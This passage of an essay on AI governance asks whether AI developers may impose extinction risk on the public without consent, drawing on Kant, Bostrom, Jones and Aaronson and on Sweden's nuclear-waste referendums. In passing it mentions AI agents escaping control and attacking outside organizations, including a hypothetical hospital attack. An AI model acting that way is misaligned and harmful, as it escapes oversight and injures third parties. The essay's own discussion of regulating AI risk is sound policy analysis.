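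Nielsen explains that the market pushes airlines and toaster makers toward safety because they lose business quickly if their products kill customers. This pressure is much weaker when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with pollution. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Tristan Harris imagined a simple remedy in which Silicon Valley would ship only products that its own children used for eight hours a day. Like making a king lead the charge, this would expose the decision-makers to some of the danger. It might improve chatbots for children, but it would not protect a hospital from an attack by an escaped AI agent.

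Kant's incentive argument is therefore weaker against AI developers for the risk of extinction, though it keeps some force because the gains are unequal. It applies almost unchanged to the risks of job losses and cyberattacks.

### Do developers claim people's lives as their own?

Kant imagines a jurist who argues that subjects are mostly the sovereign's product, so the sovereign may use them up in war as he would potatoes. No AI company claims such a right over people. OpenAI, for example, has no authority to give orders to a nurse in Brazil.

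But Kant's complaint also covered people whom a ruler merely exposed to danger. A person who risks someone else's life for his own project treats that life as his to risk, even if he denies owning it. Ordinary drivers don't do this, because they endanger pedestrians only within limits that a legislature has set. A driver who decided for herself how much danger pedestrians should accept would be taking over the legislature's job.

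If Buck reported him accurately, Compton chose a figure for acceptable risk on behalf of the whole world. OpenAI and Anthropic do something similar when they write their own thresholds for how dangerous a model may become before they restrict it. They don't treat people as property, but like rulers, they decide what dangers other people must live with. If they worked to limits set by a legislature, this part of the complaint would no longer apply.

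The jurist's principle that people may do as they like with what they have made would do little to help AI companies anyway. Torres complains that these companies exploit everything on the internet for profit. If making something gives a person rights over it, the millions of people whose writing was used to train the models have some claim to say how companies use those models.

### Force and intention

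A conscript has to leave home, obey officers and perhaps kill strangers, and the state punishes him if he refuses. A third party to AI deployment carries on with her life. The conscript loses his freedom even if he never sees a battle, so conscription wrongs people in a way that releasing a model doesn't.

But war also endangers people who never join the army. A family in a besieged town has followed no orders, yet they can still complain that the king started the war without asking them. Third parties to AI are more like this family than like the conscript. They are worse off in one respect, because nobody could flee a superintelligent system that was trying to kill everyone, whereas a family can sometimes flee a siege.

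Kant's argument also applies to harm that the ruler does not intend, so it can cover a developer who hopes that nothing will go wrong. Kant demanded consent on behalf of the ruler's own soldiers and their fellow citizens. The ruler aims to harm the enemy. He foresees his own soldiers' deaths as a side effect, but he would be delighted if they all came home.

A developer who releases a risky model doesn't intend to kill anyone, which is a good reason not to call her a murderer. But a king who risks his subjects' lives for a province doesn't intend their deaths either. Intention matters much more in the case of people in the enemy country, whom he does set out to kill or conquer. The developer may also work hard to make the model safe, but the king may buy his soldiers good armor, and on Kant's view he would still need their consent.

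### Acting in one's own name

A king declares war in the name of his country, and an elected president can say that voters gave him his office, but an AI company acts in its own name and holds no public office. If even a ruler needs people's consent before risking their lives, the company would seem to have a weaker claim to risk them without it.

One could also conclude the opposite, that AI, like cars, belongs under ordinary product law and questions about legitimacy are out of place. A carmaker doesn't need a mandate from the public, because it doesn't claim to act for the public. Nobody votes on each new model, but the carmaker has to meet safety standards and compensate people its cars injure.

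Product law works well when people can learn from accidents. After several Comets, the first commercial jets, broke apart in flight in the 1950s, their maker strengthened the cabins. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in the past 50 years. AI developers could learn the same way from bad medical advice or a faulty software update. But nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone, and no court could award damages for it.

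Developers who ask to be regulated under ordinary product law may also find it stricter than they expect. Torres imagines the head of McDonald's announcing a 25% chance that everyone who eats its burgers in the next year will die. Food inspectors would ban the burgers without first checking whether customers had consented. Scher and colleagues point out that people already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly than an extinction event with a 10% chance of happening.

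Because a company is a private actor, regulators and courts handle most of the everyday harms it causes. Its private role also gives it even less standing than a ruler to decide whether to risk a harm that no court could remedy afterwards.

### If we stop, someone worse will win

Developers who admit that AI is dangerous often say that stopping would let someone worse build it first. Amodei describes a contest between a democratic United States and an authoritarian China, and has written that "we should arm democracies with AI". According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him.

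This reasoning resembles the case for preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects a rival to become more dangerous later. In the late 1940s, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in 1949, and the nuclear war those Americans hoped to prevent has not happened. Lawyers have long required more than a prediction to justify an attack. In 1837, British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat that a rival might build a dangerous AI system in a few years doesn't meet that standard.

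Webster's standard may be too strict for a danger that nobody could reverse once it arrived. It seems fairer to ask whether the people at risk would be safer if the developer carried on, and sometimes they would be. Suppose a reckless developer working alone has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If they race, haste raises each chance by 5 percentage points. If the careful developer has an 80% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 25%, or 17%, which is lower than the 20% risk if the reckless developer worked alone.

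Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If the careful developer has only an even chance of winning, the risk is 20% and its efforts achieve nothing. Even with an 80% chance of winning, the careful developer makes everyone less safe by entering the race if the reckless one would have slowed down without a competitor and cut its risk to 15%. The reasoning is sound only if the rival would go ahead, would be more dangerous to the people exposed, and would probably lose, and if there is no safer way to stop it.

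Winning a race also achieves less than winning a war. A state that wins a preventive war can disarm its enemy, but a developer that releases a model first doesn't prevent a rival from releasing its own, and may show the rival how. The comparison is closer if the first superintelligent system would give its owner a decisive lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez that he expects whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence to have unprecedented economic and military advantages. Those advantages would make a bad winner very dangerous, but the prospect of them also gives every competitor a selfish reason to insist that it has to win.

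Developers who fear a worse winner may also fear two different things. If they fear that a Chinese system would escape human control, China's leaders have as much reason to fear it. Häggström replies to the common "but China" argument that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. If developers instead fear that China would use a controllable system to dominate other countries, they have to explain why preventing this justifies a serious risk of extinction. Compton, in Buck's account, thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and set his limit at three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times higher. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and the limit may have been too cautious, but people can't recover from extinction as they can from tyranny.

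People can also keep claiming that a project is necessary after the threat that justified it has passed. The Manhattan Project began because of fear of a German bomb, but Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942 and surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Nielsen writes that Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the project once it was clear that the Nazis were not pursuing a bomb. John Wheeler stayed, and regretted only that they had not finished sooner, because his brother had died fighting in Italy in 1944. Wheeler had a serious point, since the war kept killing people after Germany had mostly given up on the bomb. But ending the war sooner was a different justification from beating Hitler to the bomb, and the scientists never had to ask anyone outside the government whether the new justification was good enough.

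Every competitor can use the same reasoning. Häggström says that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each group thought the world would be safer if it took part, so there were four competitors instead of one.

Suppose two developers are equally careful, and each would have a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it worked alone. Each believes that its own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%. Both join the race to protect the public, and their haste adds 5 percentage points, so the risk rises to 20% whoever wins. Neither has lied, but each would have noticed the other's mistake more easily than its own.

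### An agreement instead of private judgment

Kant saw the same flaw in relations between states, where each judges its own case, and he wanted them to form a league. Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" explains what AI companies do, but not that it excuses them. He compares them to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Players who know they are in such a game have a reason to look for rules that bind them all.

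Within one country, a law can provide those rules. If OpenAI and Anthropic each fear that the other will go ahead, Congress could impose the same limits on both, so neither would fall behind. Rivals in different countries need a treaty, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one. They concede that the developers are partly right, estimating in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Developers often use that short lead to justify racing, but Scher and colleagues conclude that a pause has to include China and eventually every other country.

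Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Because neither country trusts the other, inspectors would track the specialized chips that AI training requires, so that each side could check whether the other had stopped. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

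Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, that it would mean giving up useful AI, and that it could create opportunities for authoritarian governments. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the coalition would also disrupt superintelligence projects in countries that refused to join. This again comes close to preventive war, although the coalition would act on published rules and shared inspections instead of one competitor's opinion of another. Two governments would also hold most of the power over a danger that everyone shares. Kokotajlo, who also favors verified agreements between countries, puts the odds of the future he hopes for at only 25–30%.

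Developers can fairly ask what they should do before any treaty exists, when stopping alone might change little. Their claim that they must continue is more credible if they support binding limits on themselves as well as their rivals, let outsiders check their work, and take no more risk than competition forces on them. A company that blames competition while lobbying against industry-wide rules is using its rivals as an excuse. Developers may also have more freedom than they admit. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned release, although its competitors had not stopped.

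Some people in the industry doubt that anyone can stop a technology once it becomes possible. In 2019, Altman said, "technology happens because it is possible". Nielsen replies that people will never invent most possible technologies, so it matters which institutions guide their choices. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025) described the damage from social media as "totally preventable" and urged people to choose differently with AI.

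### How far the comparison holds

The best argument against comparing developers with warring rulers is that wars always kill people and most AI releases do not. Engineers built railways and electrical grids without a public vote on each one, although both killed people from the beginning, and hardly anyone now considers this tyranny. Many of the people an AI model puts at risk also benefit from it. A government can also order a model off the market, as the US Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's, whereas no one had the authority to stop Kant's king. If this argument is right, developers are inventors supervised by governments, though the supervision may be poor.

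This is convincing for most releases, since a slightly better chatbot is more like a new car than an invasion. It is much less convincing for an attempt to build superintelligence, when a leading developer himself puts the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10% or more. A superintelligent system could kill everyone, which no railway could have done, and a government might be unable to withdraw it if releasing it proved to be a mistake. The comparison with war becomes stronger as the danger grows, and a developer who accepts that the danger is large has to justify taking the risk mainly by necessity or by the size of the benefits.

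| Feature | Ruler's war | AI development | Does Kant's argument carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | The ruler stays safe | Developers share extinction, but few lesser harms | Partly for extinction, almost fully for lesser harms |
| Ownership | The ruler treats subjects as his property | Developers claim no authority, but set the limits on others' risk | Partly |
| Compulsion | The state forces conscripts to fight | Third parties face danger without orders | Not for conscription, but yes for exposure |
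| Intention | The ruler means to harm the enemy, not his subjects | Developers mean to harm nobody | Yes, for the ruler's own subjects |
| Role | The ruler acts in the people's name | Companies act in their own | Yes for catastrophic risks, while product law can handle many others |
| Necessity | A rival may grow stronger | A rival may build dangerous AI first | Yes, unless carrying on makes people safer and no agreement is possible |

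## Can large expected benefits replace consent?

Some people accept that superintelligence could kill everyone but think the benefits are worth the risk. If it went well, it might cure most diseases and let people live for centuries. A developer might argue that the bet is so good for everyone that there is no need to ask for their consent.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Stuart Russell and others have compared AI development to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 people do every day. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months. Bypass surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds, she will gain many healthy years.

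His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 more years on average. If the chance that AI immediately kills everyone is *x*, a person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years if it is built. This is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

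If success gave people only 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life also got better, so that each year after success was worth two ordinary years, those 60 years would be worth 120 and the threshold would rise to about 67%. None of these figures is an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is.

### How long to wait

In another of Bostrom's models, delaying AI is like putting off an operation in the hope that surgeons will get better at it. Researchers reduce the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. If the risk starts at 50% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If they cut it by 90% a year, the best wait is less than two years. If they cut it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, at a 50% risk,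 because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

This model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people with decades left are unlikely to die in the next few years, so fewer of them would miss the benefits than in the model.

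Bostrom also varies his assumptions. The best wait is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and usually shorter if life after success is much better than life now. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests building such a system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He also suggests that developers let test results change the launch date.

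He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He also accepts that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could drive research underground, shift it to the military, or become a permanent ban. He thinks his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The patient's decision

If launching superintelligence is like surgery, someone should ask the people affected for their consent. A surgeon isn't entitled to operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation helps patients on average. The surgeon can respect her refusal and still treat others, but a developer who launches superintelligence can't exempt those who refuse, because the launch affects all eight billion people at once.

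A commenter objected that the paper left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analyzing the tradeoffs can help her make it. He said one can also study the consequences of different choices about AI without settling who should choose. He added that what actually happens will probably not come from the most legitimate process, so it may be more useful to ask how people can influence the outcome.

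The first part of this reply defends the paper well, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to go ahead without asking, because if the calculation is only advice to the patient, the developer still needs her consent. The second part may be realistic in predicting that nobody will ask people, but that prediction doesn't excuse a developer who could ask them.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent" and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that Bostrom's models reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, and he does not favor such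 paternalism when everyone's life may be at stake.

One of Häggström's readers disagreed, and said he would accept a 1% risk and seriously consider 20%. Häggström admitted that his evidence about ordinary people was anecdotal, but replied that someone should at least ask their permission.

Bostrom and Häggström also disagree about how much Bostrom's qualifications excuse his conclusions. Bostrom told critics that he would defend concern for existing people alone only as part of a more complex view, not as the correct view. He agreed that his models leave out many people's desire for the world not to end, and that others might well quote his conclusions without the qualifications. Häggström thinks the qualifications let Bostrom disown reckless advice that policymakers may follow anyway.

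It seems unfair to blame a philosopher for working out what one moral view implies, especially when much of his earlier work was about future generations. But the paper's first sentence makes the comparison with surgery without qualification, and a developer looking for an excuse could easily stop reading there.

### What the average hides

An average of 40 years left includes people who will die next week and children who may live into the next century. If a successful launch leaves everyone with 60 years to live, someone with *L* years left who only wants to live as long as possible gains from it when the risk of death is below 1 − *L*/60. If success leaves everyone with 1,400 years, the risk must be below 1 − *L*/1,400.

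| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking for 60 years | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 25 | 58% | 98% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 55 | 8% | 96% |

Suppose half the population has 25 years left and the other half has 55. If a launch has a 30% risk of killing everyone and success gives everyone 60 years, each person can expect 0.7 × 60, or 42 years. The launch looks worthwhile on average because it raises the mean from 40 years to 42, but the older half gain 17 expected years each while the younger half lose 13. The younger half could reasonably refuse that sacrifice.

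Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier still. He expects concern for relatives to make little difference overall, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. But someone has to decide how much extra weight the worst off should get, and the people who would bear more risk as a result have not agreed to it.

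If success really gave everyone 1,400 years, age would hardly matter. Even a person with 55 years left would gain life expectancy from the launch at any risk below 96%. A contractualist who judges by prospects might then allow the launch without asking anyone, much as the doctors could choose the riskier vaccine because it was best for each child.

This argument works only if people value 1,400 years about 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He allows for this in some of his models, which generally lengthens the optimal wait, but he applies the same attitude to risk to everyone, whereas a patient can decide for herself whether a long life is worth a gamble.

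Life expectancy also doesn't depend on how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models could stand for the share of the population expected to die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, just as it would with a 96% chance that everyone died. But about 7.7 billion people would die so that 320 million could live longer. Bostrom doesn't propose this, and hardly anyone would compare it to surgery, so a higher average can't be enough to justify a launch.

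### How much risk is wealth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies how much extinction risk would be worth taking for this. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how long to use the AI before stopping.

A further year is worthwhile as long as 1% of the value of life is less than 10% of consumption, that is, until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six, so it makes sense to start. As people get richer, additional goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises until it reaches ten.

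How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and the ratio rises very slowly. People should then keep using the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about a third.

Suppose extra wealth loses value faster, and well-being equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Well-being is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The ratio reaches ten after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. On this assumption, even unlimited wealth would not be worth a single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

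If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. That ratio is already six, so they should not start under either assumption. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to show how the model works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the danger grows with the economy. A planner should accept very little risk if the value of extra wealth falls faster than under log utility, and much more if it doesn't.

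Jones finds that large risks could be worthwhile even when extra wealth quickly loses value, if AI also greatly reduced deaths from other causes, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra goods do. This helps explain why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not much longer lives has no reason to accept risks close to those thresholds.

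People also differ in how much they would risk for money. Jones expects people with very low incomes to be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. A planner who applies one formula to everyone has to overrule some of them. Economists can estimate how people in general trade money against danger, but they can't infer from this what a particular person would agree to.

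### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, defines his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%. The name refers to the legend of Faust, a scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge.

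Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the actual danger. Aaronson later put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution. But the risk he would accept could easily have differed from the risk he estimated. Someone who would accept 2% but thinks the real risk is 20% should want developers to stop.

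Häggström treats the Faust parameter as the highest risk of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. He doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

Stating a Faust parameter is about as close as one person can come to consenting to the risk, but Aaronson can consent only for himself. If society followed the person with the lowest figure, anyone could veto AI. If several developers could each launch a dangerous system alone, the one with the highest figure would effectively choose for everyone, because it would go ahead while the others waited.

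Häggström also warns against applying the 2% figure to one release at a time. If a 2% risk were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude or Gemini. Over 35 independent decisions at 2% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total at 2%, each decision could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

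The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a common training method has a fatal flaw, and that the first model trained with it would reveal the flaw. If that model is safe, 34 more like it leave the total risk at 2%. But later models will probably be more capable, so the safety of early ones may be weak evidence about them. Either way, someone who agrees to a 2% risk for one model hasn't agreed to it for 35, and no single developer can limit the total if its competitors keep adding to it.

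### People who would die during a delay

A woman with a disease that will kill her in two years may lose her only chance of a cure if governments pause AI development for ten years without asking her. She can object that people who demand consent for launching AI should also demand it for delaying it.

Her complaint is hardest to answer when the delay achieves nothing. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose, generously, that a successful launch would have saved all of them. A year's delay would save more lives than were lost during it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18%, for example, would prevent about 160 million expected deaths. But if researchers made no progress during the year, the risk would stay the same, and people would have died during a delay that saved no one.

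A dying patient who hopes superintelligence will save her can't veto a pause, for the same reason that nobody else can veto a launch. But opponents of a launch are asking others not to endanger them, while she is asking for a treatment that others would have to risk their lives to provide. Many countries let dying patients try unapproved drugs because the patient bears nearly all the risk, but nobody could test superintelligence on her alone. A hospital may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even if the donor would almost certainly survive and the patient would die without it.

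A strict utilitarian would reject this distinction because he thinks a death from disease is as bad as a death from AI. He would look only at the numbers, which could favor either side. Someone who accepts the distinction could still object that a ban does more than withhold help. If a man holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, he can't say that he merely failed to rescue her. But he might be right to hold the lifeguard back if the rescue boat was likely to run over other swimmers. A government that bans dangerous AI work can give the same kind of reason if the danger is serious and the ban reduces it.

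A delay therefore isn't quite the same as a launch, but it still needs a justification. A company that holds back only its own model takes away nothing people were already entitled to. But a government that stops every company decides for the whole public, including the sick, and should be able to show them that it is using the time to make AI safer.

A doctor would also tell the patient about other treatments. Ordinary medical research, perhaps helped by narrower AI systems, might save some of the people who would otherwise die during a delay. Bostrom recognizes that this could change the best launch date for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because launching would be much safer by then and most people alive today could expect to live that long.

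### What would reasonable people accept?

Hypothetical consent can justify emergency surgery on an unconscious patient, but most adults can say for themselves whether they want superintelligence. Thoughtful people also disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Aaronson might accept a 2% risk, while Häggström's reader would consider 20%. Jones's simplest model gives an acceptable risk anywhere from zero to a third, depending on two assumptions that people could reasonably dispute. In Bostrom's model, even a 96% risk can be worthwhile. A developer who asks what a reasonable person would accept can therefore get almost any answer, depending on which reasonable person they choose.

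Hypothetical consent is more useful in extreme cases. Suppose an asteroid were going to kill everyone next month and only a superintelligent system could deflect it. Nearly everyone would accept a 50% risk from the system, and, as in emergency surgery, there might be no time to ask them. At the other extreme, hardly anyone would accept a 10% chance of extinction for a slightly better chatbot, so a developer couldn't claim that people would have agreed to it.

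The choice Bostrom describes is different from both. Everyone will die eventually, but most people have decades left, which is plenty of time to ask them. Large benefits are a good reason to say yes, and a developer is free to make that case. If the benefits are as large and as likely as Bostrom believes, the developer should find it easier to persuade people and has less reason to avoid asking.

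## What would count as asking the public?

Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, so permission for a danger that everyone shares would have to come from a procedure that stands in for individual consent. Sweden used one for its nuclear waste when the government gave communities that might store spent reactor fuel the power to refuse it. The fuel will stay dangerous for around 100,000 years.

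### Asking a town to store nuclear waste

SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, met protests when it drilled test holes in the 1980s. In the early 1990s it sought volunteers instead, writing to every municipality in the country, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management*. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, let SKB study their suitability and then held referendums. Voters in both said no, and SKB left. It turned to places that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

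SKB wanted to seal the fuel in copper canisters at a plant in Oskarshamn, then bury it deep in the bedrock of another municipality, Östhammar. The government had to consult both councils before its final decision, and either could veto the application (World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*). Oskarshamn approved its plant in 2018. In October 2020, Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7, with three abstentions (NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans paving way for gov’t go-ahead*, 2020). In a local poll earlier that year, 82% of respondents had supported the plan (*Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*). The government gave its permission in January 2022, nearly eleven years after SKB applied.

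Finland also gives the host municipality a veto and requires parliament to ratify the government's decision. In 2001, after the municipality of Eurajoki had accepted a repository, parliament ratified the decision by 159 votes to 3 (Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world’s first waste site*).

### Five tests

A council vote can't let each resident consent individually, as a patient does, but it can preserve much of what makes a patient's consent valuable. A procedure that stands in for individual consent should pass five tests.

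1. People decide before anyone exposes them to the risk.
2. They have accurate information about what they are deciding.
3. They can refuse, and their refusal stops the project.
4. They can withdraw their approval later.
5. Everyone exposed takes part, directly or through representatives.

Östhammar voted before anyone had buried any fuel, and the experience of Storuman and Malå suggested that SKB would accept a refusal. However, Swedish law lets the government override a municipality's veto on nuclear waste in exceptional cases. The council also had help in understanding the plan. A chart of the process by the EU advisory body EESC (2024) includes a municipal committee and a unit of civil servants who worked on the repository.

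Some council members still thought the vote came too early. They asked why the municipality was not waiting for a review of results from LOT, an experiment that bears on how fast buried copper corrodes. This account comes from *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, an environmental group that scrutinizes SKB's plans.

The procedure does less well at letting people withdraw consent. The veto applied only before the government's decision, so a later council can't use it to close the repository. But the Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) explains that the national regulator has to approve the work in stages. The regulator can therefore still stop the project if problems appear. Representation is also incomplete, because people in neighboring municipalities and the many future generations who will live above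 the fuel had no vote on the veto.

### Why a local veto can't cover a global risk

SKB needed only one suitable municipality to agree. Sweden has 290 municipalities, and if each independently had just a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would is about 95% (1 − 0.99²⁹⁰). But if a project endangered all 290 and each had a veto, a single refusal would stop it.

Storuman's refusal applied only to Storuman, and other places could still accept the waste. A town that vetoed the launch of a superintelligent system would be deciding for everyone on Earth. Swedes also had to put their existing waste somewhere, whereas nobody has built a superintelligent system that needs a site.

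A developer could copy SKB and look for a town that welcomes its data center. The town's council can accept the noise and the demand for electricity on its residents' behalf, but not the risk that a model trained there will attack a hospital in another country.

### Inspection is not permission

Several proposals would let outsiders see what AI companies are doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) sets out a plan for slowing AI development that begins by embedding outside evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

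Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it. If an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the company can still release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to begin by publishing the names of the people who can stop a system, and later to sign contracts that give an outside supervisor this power. They compare this power to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to stop production. They also want evidence that the power works, either because someone has used it or because independent observers have watched a test.

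Even giving an evaluator the power to stop a release would not count as asking the public. People outside the company might be safer, but they would not have chosen the evaluator or her standards. Her reports would be most useful to a legislature or regulator that needs accurate information before it decides. Companies may also limit what she sees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the laboratories have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

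In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law requires it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Such an agreement might make everyone safer, but a few people would still be deciding for everyone else.

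### Proposals for authorizing AI

The table applies the five tests to the main proposals, assuming that governments carry them out competently.

| Proposal | Before the risk? | Informed? | Can refuse? | Can withdraw approval? | Who is represented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License from a regulator | Yes, if it covers training | As far as tests allow | Yes | Yes, unless the weights are public | Voters in one country |
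| Referendum | Yes | Often poorly | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Voters in one country |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes | Yes | Only if a government is bound by its answer | Only if it meets again | A small sample of one country |
| Evaluators inside companies | Yes | Yes, but the public may not be | No | No | Nobody |
| Joint governance by democracies | Yes | As far as tests allow | Only if members can block each other | Same as for refusal | Voters in member states |
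| Allied public-private project | Yes | Governments are, but the public may not be | Governments can | Governments can | Voters in partner states |
| Ban until experts and the public agree | Yes | Yes, if scientists really do agree | Yes, automatically | Only if the treaty allows it | Depends on who can lift the ban |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Insurers are | Only insurers can | Insurers can cancel | Nobody |

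**Licensing.** Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants governments to regulate frontier models like airplanes. Independent testers would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model's release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators step in earlier, by requiring a risk assessment before a large training run. The run itself might eventually need their approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments do.

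Deciding early is better for third parties, because AI agents have already attacked outside organizations during training and testing. But regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so Belfield uses computing power as a rough guide to how dangerous it might be. By November 2026, Amodei also wanted risk assessments before training, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

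A license counts as public permission only if elected representatives decide how much danger is acceptable. Regulators certify new airplanes without a public vote on each one, but they do so under laws that legislatures passed. If Congress only told an agency to keep the risks of AI "acceptable", officials would have to choose a numerical limit for everyone, much as Compton reportedly did before the first nuclear test. Congress could instead debate the limit in public and leave the agency to judge whether a model meets it.

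Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably work out how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to a system that approves any model in which testers find no fault. It is less serious if the developer has to show that the model is safe, because a regulator who can't tell then has to refuse approval.

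Aviation also shows why it matters who does the testing. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. It grounded the aircraft, for 20 months, only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

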